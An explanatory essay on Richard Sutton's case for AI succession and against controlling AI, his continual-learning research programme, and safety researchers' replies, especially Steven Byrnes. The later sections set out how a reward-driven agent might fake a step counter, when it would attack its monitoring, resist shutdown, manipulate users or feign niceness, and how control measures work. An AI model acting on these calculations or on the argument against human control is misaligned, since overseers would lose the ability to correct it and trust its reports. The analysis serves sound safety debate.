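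Agüera y Arcas accepted a good deal of what Sutton said that day. He agreed that the economy's embrace of automation raises serious questions about whether human agency will become obsolete, and he liked Sutton's ecological description of technology, but he objected to mixing it with talk of dominance. Gillian Hadfield, who directed the University of Toronto institute that held the conference, moderated the session. According to Rifat, the speakers agreed that people need to move beyond dominance hierarchies and that recent progress makes it worth rethinking the principles behind the design of AI. Neither point decides the argument about control. A safety researcher can dislike dominance hierarchies as much as Sutton does and want to control AI to keep it from dominating people.

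### Raising an AI

In an interview that IBM published in Japanese, Sutton compares AIs with children. Parents guide and teach their children, who then become independent, and he expects the same of AI. He thinks people should teach AIs values rather than program them in. Children who see compassion, fairness and cooperation at home take on those values, and he believes AIs can learn in the same way. He warns that if people treat AIs as adversaries, they may build systems that resist them.

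An agent with goals of its own will achieve less of what it wants if people switch it off or rewrite it. If it expects them to do this, it has a reason to hide its intentions or stop them. Control could then cause the conflict it was meant to prevent, whereas an agent that expected fair treatment would have less to gain from fighting.

Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award in 2018 and is one of the best-known researchers to warn about AI, has said that developing agents programmed to preserve themselves could prove catastrophic, according to BetaKit. Both he and Sutton take seriously the possibility that an AI might resist people, but Sutton's solution is to give it no reason to resist, while Bengio warns against making self-preserving agents at all.

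A drawback of Sutton's solution is that people would have to trust the AI before they knew what it wanted. Trust works well if the AI's goals are compatible with theirs, but otherwise they have given up their means of stopping it. Control also need not be hostile. Parents lock the medicine cabinet while teaching their child to be sensible, without regarding her as an enemy. The comparison with parenting also assumes that training an AI is enough like bringing up a child for the lessons to stick, which safety researchers dispute.

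When Patel proposed that developers teach AI sound values as parents do, he asked for "robust and steerable and prosocial values". Sutton questioned the word "prosocial", and Patel suggested "high integrity" instead, meaning an AI that is honest and refuses to take part when a request or goal seems harmful. Sutton ended his reply with "That's all good" but did not address "steerable", the term closest to control.

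Sutton's position is compatible with much of what people call alignment. He says people may teach an AI fairness and cooperation by example and arrange its surroundings so that cooperation benefits it. He did not object to the honesty and refusal of harm that Patel mentioned. Owners may keep tools such as self-driving cars under full control. An AI's values may also roughly match people's, as one person's values match another's. He rejects fixing a capable agent's goals so that it always serves people's goals, and having an authority require this of every developer.

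The alignment Sutton allows does not give people control, though. An AI with integrity would sometimes refuse its makers, and its good values might lead it to refuse to be switched off if it believed that would do harm. This is presumably why Patel asked for steerable values.

### Who gains from the fear

Sutton has also attacked the motives behind the warnings. In Shanghai on 11 September 2025 he called the fear of AI overblown and said that "certain organizations and people that benefit from it" stir it up, according to the Shanghai government report. He was referring to fears such as bias, job losses and human extinction, and he thought they came partly from AI becoming a political issue and a subject of competition between countries. He does not name an organization, explain how it benefits or offer evidence in either this report or the one in Xinmin Evening News.

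Six months earlier, he had spoken differently about his colleagues, telling BetaKit that he was disappointed in fellow researchers for "playing into" the possible demonization of their field and that his greatest fear was that AI would become a scapegoat for the world's problems. This suggests that he regards them as misguided, not as profiteers. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner at another Canadian institute, have both signed letters warning about AI, which seems unlikely to benefit them, since the field's growth made them famous.

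Nobody seems to have published a direct answer to the Shanghai charge. But in March Barto had already made nearly the opposite one, criticizing AI companies for being "motivated by business incentives" and saying he did not see them taking the precautions that are normal in engineering. People who favor fast AI development can also profit from it, and Sutton himself was working for Keen Technologies, an AI startup, when he gave the Shanghai speech. His job does not make him wrong about the danger, any more than a safety organization's need for donations makes it wrong, so people would still have to examine the arguments.

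Sutton does not appear to have commented on the 2026 calls to slow AI development, so his position has to be inferred. His last known statement on control was for the Los Angeles talk in February, before that summer's calls. His MIT lecture in May and his appearance on the Sequoia Capital podcast covered other topics. Judging by his Edmonton list, he would count a compulsory slowdown as centralized control. A company that slowed down voluntarily would be harder for him to criticize, since he makes a similar choice when he declines military work. But his list also includes letters calling for a pause, which cannot force anyone to stop, so he may object to more than compulsory measures.

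## How the succession view relates to reinforcement-learning research programmes

Sutton's opinions about succession attract attention partly because he is also trying to build the kind of machine he thinks will take over. He has worked on a general learning agent at a university, a nonprofit institute and two startups. His former student David Silver is working on a similar agent with far more money. Whether Sutton's politics influenced the research depends on what these people are building and why they say they are building it.

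### "The Bitter Lesson"

Sutton posted "The Bitter Lesson" on his website in March 2019. He wrote that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had repeatedly built human experts' knowledge into their programs. These programs improved for a while and then stalled, and programs that relied on more computation overtook them. The computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, won mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions. Sutton thinks search and learning are the two methods that can keep making use of extra computing power. He concluded that the contents of minds are too complicated to write down, so researchers should build in only the methods that let a machine discover them.

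In the essay, Sutton writes about getting better performance, not about who should hold power or whether AI should replace anyone. When Patel asked whether its argument would still hold once AI did the research, Sutton called it an empirical observation about 70 years of history that need not apply to the next 70.

Sutton told Sequoia Capital that large language models are both a good and a bad example of the bitter lesson. They became much more capable by using far more computation, as the essay would suggest. But their knowledge comes from text that people wrote, which is limited, so he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. Patel asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton agreed that this is possible in principle. In practice, he said, researchers who start from human knowledge get locked into it, though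 he admitted he was speculating about the reason. His case against language models therefore depends on a historical pattern repeating, and developers who add reinforcement learning to language models are betting that it won't.

Go offers the best evidence for his side. Sequoia Capital partners Huang and Lin write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that AlphaGo's rating rose from about 3,700 to more than 5,000 when Silver's team stopped training it on human games and trained it entirely through self-play. On that rating scale, a 400-point lead means about ten wins for every loss, so a 1,300-point lead means roughly 1,800. But the team also improved the network and the training method, so removing human data can't explain the whole gain. Go also has exact rules and an undisputed winner, unlike most situations in life.

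### A world too big to learn in advance

In *The Big World Hypothesis and its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sutton and Khurram Javed, then his doctoral student, set out a second principle, that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains many other agents. An agent can therefore know the world only approximately, and the most useful approximation depends on which part of the world it is in. A new employee, for example, has to learn how the company works and what a particular client likes, which no school could have taught her. On this view, an agent should never stop learning.

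Sonya Huang, one of the podcast's hosts, objected that developers can generate unlimited artificial data and that some self-driving car companies train their systems mostly in simulators. Javed replied that engineers had to keep correcting those simulators by hand whenever they failed to match real roads. He gave the example of a drone that navigates by echoes, as a bat does. Someone who wanted to generate training data for it would first need experts who already knew how to do it, while a drone that learned from its own flights would not. He accepts simulation but wants the agent to build its own simulator and correct it from experience.

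This shows that learning from experience could go beyond human expertise, but not how much a system loses when it stops learning. A self-driving car that learns nothing after it leaves the factory may still drive well enough to sell, and its makers can update it every few months.

Javed also concluded from the hypothesis that two of the largest systems in the world could not fully model each other, because each would be as complex as the other. No single system could learn everything, so there would always be several, each learning from its own experience. Sutton told the hosts to expect many minds with a "single design".

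### The Alberta Plan

Sutton, Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski, all at the University of Alberta, turned these ideas into a research schedule in *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022). Its twelve steps are, in plain words:

1. Learn continually from features that the researchers supply. A feature is a signal that stands for some aspect of the situation.
2. Find new features.
3. Predict many different signals, not only reward.
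4. Choose actions while still learning.
5. Predict the average reward per step, which suits an agent whose life has no natural end.
6. Choose actions well in tasks that never finish.
7. Plan for the highest average reward.
8. Combine all this with a learned model that predicts one step ahead.
9. Decide which situations are worth planning about, and explore.
10. Let the agent set itself subtasks, learn skills for them and plan with those skills.
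11. Put everything together in OaK.
12. Use such an agent to amplify the intelligence of another agent, such as a person.

Sutton told Sequoia Capital that step two, in which deep networks learn continually, is almost the most important because it makes everything else possible. The plan's last step is closest to succession. It describes a computational "exo-cerebellum" that would supply a person with predictions, and an "exo-cortex" that would also help her plan. Someone with such an aid would be an augmented human in the sense of Sutton's forecast, but the plan describes her as a user and includes no claim that she would take over from anyone.

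### How OaK would work

OaK is short for Options and Knowledge. An option is a skill that combines a way of behaving with a rule for when to stop, such as walking to the door and stopping there. According to Sutton's abstract for *The Oak Architecture*, the design's three special features are that all its parts learn continually, each weight has its own adjustable learning rate, and the agent keeps creating new abstractions. Another version of the abstract, from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, most emphasizes agents that learn from "first-person experience".

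The agent creates abstractions in five steps, which a kitchen robot can illustrate:

1. It constructs a feature. Part of its network comes to respond whenever there is a cup in its hand, though nobody told it that cups matter.
2. It poses a subtask, which is to bring about a situation where that feature is strong.
3. It learns an option that solves the subtask, in this case a way of picking up cups.
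4. It learns a model of the option, which predicts where the robot will end up and how much reward it will collect on the way.
5. It plans with the model. It can now consider "pick up the cup, then go to the sink" without simulating every movement of its fingers.

Through planning, the agent also learns which options are useful, and it can then build new features on top of the old ones. In Shanghai in July 2026, Sutton criticized developers whose "world models" merely simulate low-level physics (Hu, 2026, *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*, an article from the news site The Paper, reprinted by ScienceNet). He thinks a proper model should predict things such as whether one would be happy after taking a certain job.

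The second step needs a safeguard, because a robot that cared only about holding cups might smash everything between it and the cupboard. Sutton, Marlos Machado and colleagues dealt with this in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023). In simplified form, the agent scores each attempt at a subtask like this:

score = R1 + γR2 + ... + γᵏ⁻¹Rk + γᵏ(V + κx)

The attempt ends after k steps. V is the ordinary value of the situation where it ends, x is the strength of the feature there, and κ (kappa) is the bonus for achieving the feature. The R terms are the robot's normal rewards, so harm done on the way lowers the attempt's score. If the cup earns a bonus of 5, V is zero and γ is 1, a hasty attempt that breaks a glass, at a reward of −4, scores 1. A careful attempt that loses 1 for taking longer scores 4, so the robot learns to be careful. But if the designers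 forgot to penalize broken glass, the formula would not discourage the robot from breaking it.

Sutton admitted in Shanghai that nobody can build OaK yet. He told Sequoia Capital that the field has no example of an agent that learns a model and then plans with it, though he allowed that there might be a counterexample. MuZero, from Silver's group at Google DeepMind, is one, since it learned models of games and planned with them. Javed's narrower claim, that nobody has done this with abstractions the agent discovered for itself, is easier to defend.

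### Keeping a network able to learn

The strongest experimental support for the programme concerns step two. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (*Nature*, 2024), Shibhansh Dohare, J. Fernando Hernandez-Garcia, Qingfeng Lan and colleagues, including Sutton, asked whether ordinary deep networks keep their plasticity, the ability to learn something new.

In one experiment they used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. They trained a network to tell apart one pair of categories after another, for thousands of pairs. Later pairs were no harder on average than earlier ones, so a network that kept its ability to learn should have done equally well on them. The standard network's accuracy fell from 89 percent on an early pair to 77 percent on the 2,000th, about the same as a linear model. Guessing would give 50 percent.

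In another experiment, the researchers trained a network on images from five categories, then added five categories at a time until there were 100. They kept the old images in the training data so that the network never had to remember images it no longer saw. By the end it was about five percentage points less accurate than a network trained on all 100 categories from scratch. The team also used reinforcement learning to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk, changing the friction of the ground every two million steps. With the standard algorithm, the robot did well at first and then got worse.

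The networks were losing their ability to learn. Many of their units had stopped responding to any input, others had come to duplicate one another, and the weights had grown large. A network's weights are random before training, which gives learning many different starting points. Sutton thinks the ability to learn declines because training uses up this variety.

Continual backpropagation extends backpropagation, the standard procedure for working out how each weight contributed to an error and adjusting the weight. It also keeps a running score for each unit, based on how active the unit is and how strongly it influences the next layer, and occasionally replaces a few of the lowest-scoring units with fresh random ones. A new unit has no influence on the next layer at first, so it cannot disturb what the network already does, and the algorithm exempts it from replacement for a while so that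 it has time to become useful. If the algorithm replaces one unit in 100,000 per update, a layer of 512 units gets a new one about every 195 updates. With this small change, networks went on learning new pairs of categories throughout the sequence.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues refined the remedy in 2025, reporting that in small networks, and in networks with layer normalization (a common technique for keeping signals at a steady size), replacing single weights works better than replacing whole units. Mohamed Elsayed, Gautham Vasan and Rupam Mahmood, also at Alberta, addressed a related problem in *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (2024). Deep reinforcement learning usually stores past experience and trains on it repeatedly. Their algorithms learn from each moment once and then discard it, and they matched the efficiency of standard methods on several benchmarks.

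None of this solves catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new destroys old knowledge. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that forgetting is "totally curable" by giving each weight its own learning rate. Most weights would change very slowly, so a new example would alter only the few that needed it. This is different from the method his team tested in *Nature*. Sutton published a way of adjusting learning rates individually in 1992, but he said he hoped to combine the two ideas at scale in the next couple of years. The largest network in the *Nature* experiments had about 11 million weights, and he now wants to build one roughly 90,000 times as large.

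### Openmind, Keen and Oak Lab

Sutton co-founded the Openmind Research Institute in 2023 to do basic research on AI. According to NUS News, he said in his Singapore lecture that the institute operates through decentralized cooperation, with authority spread over several levels. This is the most direct connection he has drawn between his political ideas and his research.

According to The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton’s new venture*, he joined Keen Technologies in September 2023, after DeepMind closed the Edmonton laboratory he helped to lead. Carmack, famous for the games *Doom* and *Quake*, had founded Keen in Dallas to build AGI. In 2025 Carmack showed a robot that watched an old Atari console through a camera and physically moved the joystick, learning in real time. This set-up suits the big world hypothesis because a physical joystick sticks and lags in ways a simulated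 one doesn't.

Sutton and Javed left in July 2026 to found Oak Lab. Sutton praised Carmack, and The Next Web quotes him as wanting "a slightly different path toward understanding intelligence". He called today's deep-learning methods weak and inefficient, and said they need to be thoroughly reworked. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* calls the company a boutique firm, and Javed told Sequoia Capital that it will grow slowly because each new hire has to come to share the founders' view.

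Oak Lab's long-term aim is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. The lab wants algorithms that work without storing or replaying data. Javed conceded that the target is impossible today, because just keeping a trillion parameters in current memory chips would take more than 20 watts. He thinks better hardware and the right algorithms could make it possible in five to ten years. According to Jin, Sutton said in July that ordinary computers waste energy moving data between memory and processor, and that a more brain-like machine would compute where the data is stored. Javed also predicted that results would get worse before they got better, and that large laboratories with products to sell could not accept this.

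Oak Lab is a business, and Sutton is less open there than at Openmind. He told reporters that both aim to understand intelligence and share that understanding with the world. But he said that some core technology needs patent protection in the short term, because income from it can pay for more research. He doubts that any technical secret lasts for long. He also argued that making advanced knowledge more transparent lowers the risk of misuse, though Jin's transcript doesn't include an explanation of how. Openness lets more people look for dangers and prepare defenses, but it also lets people misuse a discovery without having to make it themselves.

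### David Silver's company

Silver led AlphaGo and AlphaZero at DeepMind. He left in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company founded in November 2025. He wants to build what he calls a "superlearner", an agent that learns all skills and knowledge from its own experience, without imitation or pre-training on human data. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* quotes his aim as an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge".

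This is close to Sutton's method, and the two men wrote the paper "Welcome to the Era of Experience" together in 2025. Their resources are very different, though. Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round, and its investors value it at about $5 billion. In June the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing and planned to use Nvidia's latest processors (Stanciuc 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). In September it named six new cofounders, mostly researchers (Kahn 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Sutton hopes for an agent that could run on as little power as a bicycle lamp, while Silver is buying computing power on the scale of a large AI company.

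The British government has also invested in Silver's laboratory, through a state body called Sovereign AI. Sovereign AI quotes the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, as wanting Britain to be "an AI maker" and not merely a taker. Sutton runs Openmind so that no country can dominate its results, and a national stake in a private laboratory fits poorly with that aim. Silver uses the same method but evidently did not see it as a reason to keep governments at a distance.

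### Where the research and the succession view overlap

Sutton avoids building human knowledge into AI systems because he thinks it eventually holds them back. This is a technical claim, independent of whether human values deserve a special place in the future. AlphaZero, for example, plays chess without learning from human games, but people still decide when to run it. Sutton's technical choice also weakens one of his arguments for succession. He invites people to regard AIs as their offspring, but an agent that learned nothing from people would resemble them less than a language model does. Moravec regarded machines as humanity's children because they would inherit its culture. Javed told Sequoia Capital that an agent's experience should include contact with human culture, which would partly close this gap.

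In reinforcement learning, an agent's goals come from its reward function, which Sutton told Patel is "arbitrary". A chess program is rewarded for winning, and a squirrel may be rewarded for getting nuts. On this theory, human purposes are only one possible basis for reward. That agrees with Sutton's view that human goals have no automatic priority, but it also leaves designers free to choose a reward that serves people. The theory is therefore equally useful to people who want to control AI and people who don't.

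Two more of Sutton's ideas shift the choice of goals from the designer to the agent. He said in Shanghai that he wants to give the agent all the power to define its own subproblems. He also wants it to find learning itself rewarding. He told Jin and other reporters that a baby drops a toy once it has nothing more to learn from it, and that an agent able to measure its own progress could do the same. Both ideas make technical sense, because no designer could list every useful skill in advance and an agent that never explores learns little. But an agent that found learning rewarding would spend some of its effort on things nobody had asked for, which would make it a little less like a tool and closer to Sutton's free individuals.

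Sutton's idea of many minds fits his politics best. He defends decentralized cooperation by arguing that if no mind can know everything, different minds will know different things and can gain by trading. The big world hypothesis implies a limit on what each mind can know, but it gives no reason why control over many minds would be divided. One company could own every copy of the single design he describes, and copies that all began from the same trained agent might share its flaws.

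The most technical parts of the programme have no visible link to succession. Replacing worn-out units and using separate learning rates would help a factory robot as much as an AI that succeeded humans. Sutton and Javed give similarly neutral reasons for the 20-watt target, citing waste, cost and biology. If they reached the target, however, it would weaken governments' ability to restrict computing power, which depends on capable AI needing a great deal of it. Sutton opposes such limits, and they would be almost impossible to enforce on machines that ran on 20 watts. He does not appear to have given this as a reason for the target.

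Sutton's politics have clearly shaped his practice on open publication. Research on learning from experience doesn't require a laboratory to give its results away, and he defends doing so on political grounds. Even here the influence has limits, as Oak Lab's patents show.

### How people could correct these agents

Developers of language models usually train a model, test it, correct its faults and then stop changing its weights. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that this is how people keep a language model's knowledge correct, and he wants to replace it. He said his biggest ambition is a mind that keeps its own knowledge coherent instead of "drifting off into crazy land". The mind would do this by comparing its predictions with what happens.

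That would correct false beliefs, but an agent can predict the world perfectly and still pursue something its owners never wanted, and its predictions would not reveal the problem. Continual learning also makes testing harder, because an agent that passed a test might later behave differently. Neither founder raised safety in that conversation.

The Alberta Plan has no step devoted to safety or to correction by people. In OaK, the reward-respecting subtask keeps the agent's invented goals subordinate to its main reward, which limits what it would do to achieve them. This restraint works only as far as the main reward is right, and a person who noticed a mistake in the reward would have to correct it and wait for the agent to learn again. Oak Lab's announced aims are technical. The safety argument Sutton has made publicly for his organizations is about openness and concerns misuse by people.

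Silver and Sutton addressed the matter more directly in "Welcome to the Era of Experience", proposing to adapt an agent's reward to feedback from its users. They also acknowledged that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents act alone for long periods, which calls for a high standard of trust. *The Superlearner*, by Ineffable investor Index Ventures, mentions talks with Silver about governance and the company's obligations, a promising subject, but does not describe a mechanism. Ineffable's method may offer another safeguard. Huang and Lin describe an agent that learns "in a world built to teach it", and developers could watch such an agent inside a simulation before letting it act outside. Huang and Lin present the artificial world as a way to teach the agent and do not claim that it makes the agent safer.

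### Same method, different views of the future

Silver shares more of Sutton's method than almost anyone, but his public statements about his company do not include Sutton's claim that humanity will and should give way to AI. Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver* quotes an interview with *Wired* in which he said a superintelligence should discover new forms of science, technology, government or economics for itself. A superintelligence could discover a form of government without governing. Silver also calls his mission "first contact with superintelligence", a phrase normally used for meeting aliens, whereas Sutton told his Edmonton audience that AI should not seem alien at all. None of this shows that Silver rejects succession, since he may simply have chosen not to discuss it.

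Carmack's view of succession is unclear, despite his three years of working with Sutton. On risk, he told the magazine *Dallas Innovates* in 2023 that he expected AGI to appear first as something like a toddler, able to learn but far from brilliant. Engineers, developmental psychologists and other scientists could then study and teach it. This implies that AGI would arrive gradually, with plenty of time to correct problems. Sutton also compares AIs with children, but Carmack was describing a stage of research, not arguing that AIs should succeed humans.

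Barto is the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning does not lead to the succession view. He developed the method with Sutton, yet his public warnings are about careless releases by AI companies. Schmidhuber, who worked on learning agents separately, reached a similar conclusion to Sutton's.

Sutton's research and his views on succession seem to be connected mostly by a shared attitude, that humans are not special. He told Sequoia Capital that it is "hubristic" to stress how people differ from other animals, and he told Patel that someone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. In Toronto he objected to putting human objectives first. A researcher who thinks this way has a reason to look for principles of learning that apply to any mind, and he will also find it easier to accept that another kind of mind might take the lead. There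 is little sign, however, that a wish for succession guided the algorithms, several of which Sutton was developing decades before his known statements on the subject began in 2022.

Sutton presented the succession view alongside his research programme in a 2025 technical talk on OaK at a reinforcement-learning conference at the University of Alberta. According to notes by a listener, galtay, he began by saying that superintelligent agents are coming, that they will be good for the world, and that the path to them runs through reinforcement learning. He then named inadequate learning algorithms as the biggest obstacle. An engineer could accept his point about the algorithms and use OaK without believing that the agents will be good for the world.

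## The safety researchers' case for control

Some of the researchers who most want people to keep control of AI agree with Sutton that learning from experience will produce superhuman agents, and that is what worries them. An agent that learns from reward learns whatever behavior brings reward, and it may or may not come to care about the people who benefit from that behavior. An agent that is indifferent to people, but understands that they control its reward and its off switch, has as much reason as a caring agent to treat them well while they still have that control.

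Watching the agent helps less as it becomes more capable, because a capable agent can work out which kinds of cheating people would notice and avoid only those. It then looks just like an agent with good intentions until nobody can stop it. These researchers conclude that people should keep the power to correct or shut down such agents, at least until they have better evidence of an agent's goals than its good behavior.

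### Rewards drawn from the world

Silver and Sutton (2025) propose a way to reward AI agents in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They object that companies train language models on experts' judgments of advice that nobody has yet followed. An agent trained this way can't discover a cake recipe that tastes better than experts would guess from reading it. Silver and Sutton prefer "grounded" rewards, which depend on what happens after the agent acts. A health assistant could learn from its user's resting heart rate, a language tutor from exam results, and a scientific agent from measured carbon dioxide levels. People can also supply grounded rewards, for example by eating the cake and reporting whether they liked it.

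An agent that pursued one fixed signal would not do whatever its user asked, so they suggest a second learning system that sets the reward. A neural network takes in the agent's dealings with the user and the world, and puts out a single number. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might, in simplified form, compute this:

reward = w1 × heart rate score + w2 × sleep score + w3 × step score

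The user also reports how satisfied she is, and the network uses her reports to adjust the weights w1, w2 and w3 or to add other signals. As the agent learns to raise the signals, the network learns which increases satisfy the user. Silver and Sutton expect a small amount of human feedback to guide a large amount of autonomous learning this way.

Silver and Sutton admit that agents that learn from experience would increase some risks, partly because systems that do not think in human ways may be harder to interpret. But they also claim safety benefits. The agent could notice that it was distressing people and change its behavior. If it had begun by maximizing paperclips, signs of human concern would alter its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They also think that physical experiments may slow down any AI that improves itself, because experiments such as drug trials take time.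 They compare correcting rewards to the way people revise the goals they set for one another when someone games those goals, and they accept that neither method guarantees perfect alignment.

That comparison holds as long as the person who sets the goal can still change it. A salesman who games his bonus usually can't stop his employer from rewriting the scheme, but a much more capable agent might be able to stop people from changing its goal.

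### What honesty is worth to a fitness agent

Suppose a fitness agent gets a daily reward that depends on the steps its user's tracker records. Honest coaching earns 0.6 a day, but the agent could earn 1.0 by faking the step counter. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a constant daily reward returns 100 times its value, so honest coaching returns 60 and faking returns 100.

Now suppose that on each day of faking there is a chance p that the user discovers the trick and shuts the agent down for good, which ends all reward. The value of faking, V, is today's reward plus the discounted value of carrying on if the user has noticed nothing:

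V = 1 + 0.99 × (1 − p) × V

This gives V = 1 / (1 − 0.99(1 − p)), which equals 60 when p is about 0.0067. Honesty is therefore the better choice only if the daily chance of detection exceeds about 0.7 percent, or roughly one discovery every 150 days. Surprise inspections averaging one a year would not be enough, because faking would still be worth about 79. Monthly inspections would reduce that to about 23.

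Fairly light monitoring keeps the agent honest, but only if the punishment is final. In Silver and Sutton's scheme, a user's dissatisfaction would lead the network to stop relying on the step counter, and the agent would go back to earning 0.6 a day. Even if the user noticed on the first day, the agent would collect 1 + 0.99 × 60 = 60.4, slightly more than it could earn by honest coaching. This kind of correction ends each trick but gives the agent no reason to avoid the next one. A designer could add a penalty for every trick the user discovers, but that would also reward the agent for hiding its tricks better.

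An agent's ability also affects whether it behaves honestly. Suppose monitoring is strict enough that the agent does better by being honest, but it has one chance to disable the monitoring. If it succeeds, it can fake the counter forever, which is worth 100. If it fails, the user shuts it down and it gets nothing. The agent does better by trying when its chance of success is above 60 percent. If that chance rises from 59 to 61 percent, the agent switches from coaching honestly to attacking the monitoring, even though its goal has not changed and its years of honest service gave no warning.

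### Byrnes's reply to Silver and Sutton

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who has worked for years on aligning agents of this type, answered the proposal in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He accepts the forecast that agents will become superhuman mainly by learning from experience. He uses "technical alignment problem" to mean the question of what source code to write if you want an agent to care about some particular thing.

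Byrnes describes two ways to get this wrong. In specification gaming, the reward function rewards something its programmer did not want. An agent playing a boat-racing game, for example, collected points by spinning in circles while on fire instead of following the course. In goal misgeneralization, the value function that the agent uses to judge plans differs from the reward function in situations new to the agent. Byrnes's clearest example is that many people refuse to try an addictive drug because they do not want to become addicts, even though their brains would find it highly rewarding. Some alcoholics take medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which amounts to editing their own reward function. Such behavior is admirable in a person but alarming in an agent whose programmer is relying on the reward function to shape what it wants.

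Byrnes points out that specification gaming could make the fitness agent dangerous. An agent rewarded for heart rate, sleep and steps could force its user to exercise on pain of death, attach the tracker to a paint shaker, or drug the user to lengthen his sleep. An agent rewarded for Spanish exam results in five years' time could copy itself, steal money in case it came in useful, and bribe the examiner. These plans sound absurd because any decent person knows what the user meant. The agent might also know what the user meant and still get no reward for respecting it.

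Byrnes does not think feedback from the user would fix this either. If the user's satisfaction counts toward the reward, the agent can raise it by bullying or manipulating the user. The network that sets the reward can choose among perhaps a hundred signals, but Byrnes calls this a "100-dimensional snake pit", because choosing cleverly does not help if every option is dangerous. He supports the claim with examples, not a proof, and invites anyone to write down a reward function so that he can show how an agent would game it. The claim is plausible for the signals Silver and Sutton mention, because each is a measurement that a capable enough agent can corrupt.

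Byrnes expects engineers to keep building impressive agents without solving this problem. They train an agent, see it do something silly, change the reward or the environment and try again. This works for an agent in a boat-racing game. It fails once an agent plans well enough to see its programmers' corrections as an obstacle and prepare ways around them. Until then the agents would keep improving and earning money, so their commercial success would give no warning of the failure.

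An obvious remedy is to reward the agent only for short-term results, which would remove most of its reason to overpower people. Researchers at Google DeepMind, Silver's former employer, have developed a related method called MONA. It rewards an agent for each step separately and relies on people to judge whether the step looks sensible in the long run, so the agent gains nothing from schemes they do not understand. Byrnes finds this too limiting and agrees with Silver and Sutton that an AGI probably needs long-term goals. But for him the danger is the agent's ability to find strategies no human would think of, which they present as a main attraction of learning from experience.

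He also rejects the choice he thinks Sutton presents, between building superintelligence as fast as possible and preventing it forever through a world dictatorship. He calls this an "outrageously false dichotomy", because people could also build superintelligence that wants to treat them well. He suspects that a suitable reward function exists, since some very intelligent and ambitious people are kind. But he says that nobody has found it, and that anyone without a plan should describe agents of this kind as a threat, not an opportunity.

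### Objections from his readers

One commenter argued on Silver's behalf that the sketch is incomplete, but that alignment is an ordinary engineering problem and researchers will have time to improve their solution before AIs can do anything catastrophic. Byrnes replied that nobody knows the problem has a practical solution until somebody finds one. The two also disagree about whether failures will be visible and survivable while engineers learn from them. Engineering failures usually are, but the fitness agent that turns on its monitors at 61 percent shows how an early warning could fail to appear.

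Another commenter argued that companies will have to solve specification gaming to make money, because an AI that games its reward when doing research will write papers that look good but do not work, which are useless to its owner. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which someone gives an AI $100,000 and promises to press its reward button if they can withdraw $1 billion from the account, after a year spent checking for lawbreaking. They don't need to define good business, because they can see whether the money is there. The method, which he compares to controlling an addict by being the only supplier of the drug, works until the AI can take the button.

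The commenter thought an AI that kept to such terms could also do alignment research, since checking a solution is easier than finding one. Byrnes disagreed, because the AI would look for arguments that convince people, and experts have argued about alignment for years without agreeing on which arguments are right. He seems to have the better case on this point, because it is easy to verify that a billion dollars is in the bank, but there is no comparable way to check that a theory of alignment will hold for a machine smarter than you.

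Jeremy Gillen, another alignment researcher, made a more technical objection in a separate exchange. Byrnes had said there is no principled difference between a clever solution and an exploit, except that people are happy with one and not the other. Gillen replied that an exploit takes advantage of a gap between the stated goal and the real one, and that people can detect it by holding back some information about what they really want. A user could take a doctor's treadmill test that never affects the fitness agent's reward. If her step count rose sharply while her test results stayed flat, she would know the agent had found an exploit. In the arithmetic above, this raises the chance of detection, and shutting the agent down whenever the two measures diverge would be the final punishment. The method works as long as the agent cannot discover the test or tamper with it.

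Some safety researchers doubt that anyone will solve alignment in time, so they concentrate on control, which aims to get useful work even from an AI with terrible motives. A commenter who favors this approach pointed out that people can reset an AI's memory before it learns to defeat their defenses, which jailers can't do with human prisoners. Byrnes thinks it is a bad plan to rely on restraining hostile agents that keep getting more capable. He is closer here to Sutton, who also warns against making adversaries of AIs. Resetting would also set back the continually learning agents Sutton wants, because restoring last month's copy of an agent would erase everything it had learned since.

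### Why a good upbringing might not work

Sutton expects people to teach AIs values as parents teach children. Byrnes writes in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* that it is tempting but mistaken to think that raising an AGI in a loving human family would be enough to make it safe. Children are born with drives that an upbringing can work on. In *New version of Intro to brain-like AGI safety*, Byrnes argues that all human desires, including those for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from the brain's innate reward function. A programmer would have to write an AGI's reward function, and if it were wrong, the AGI would be "callously indifferent to human welfare".

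Byrnes gives the example of a man called Ahmed queuing for ice cream. Anyone who watches him learns that standing there leads to ice cream. Most people also feel some pull to copy him, especially if they admire him, because they have an innate wish to fit in. Someone without social drives would learn only the fact, and would join only if he wanted ice cream. Byrnes adds that psychologists who tried to teach empathy to psychopaths sometimes taught them to fake it better. An AGI without the right drives could likewise grow up in a loving home and understand its family perfectly without caring about any of them.

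Byrnes considers language models a partial exception. A model that learns to predict human text then produces similar text, so it picks up human manners without any motive to imitate people. He therefore takes the apparent niceness of today's chatbots as some evidence, with reservations, that they are not secretly callous. But he thinks that if one of the agents Silver and Sutton describe seemed nice, it would almost certainly be pretending. If he is right, leaving human data behind, as Sutton wants to, would remove the part of current systems that most resembles a human upbringing.

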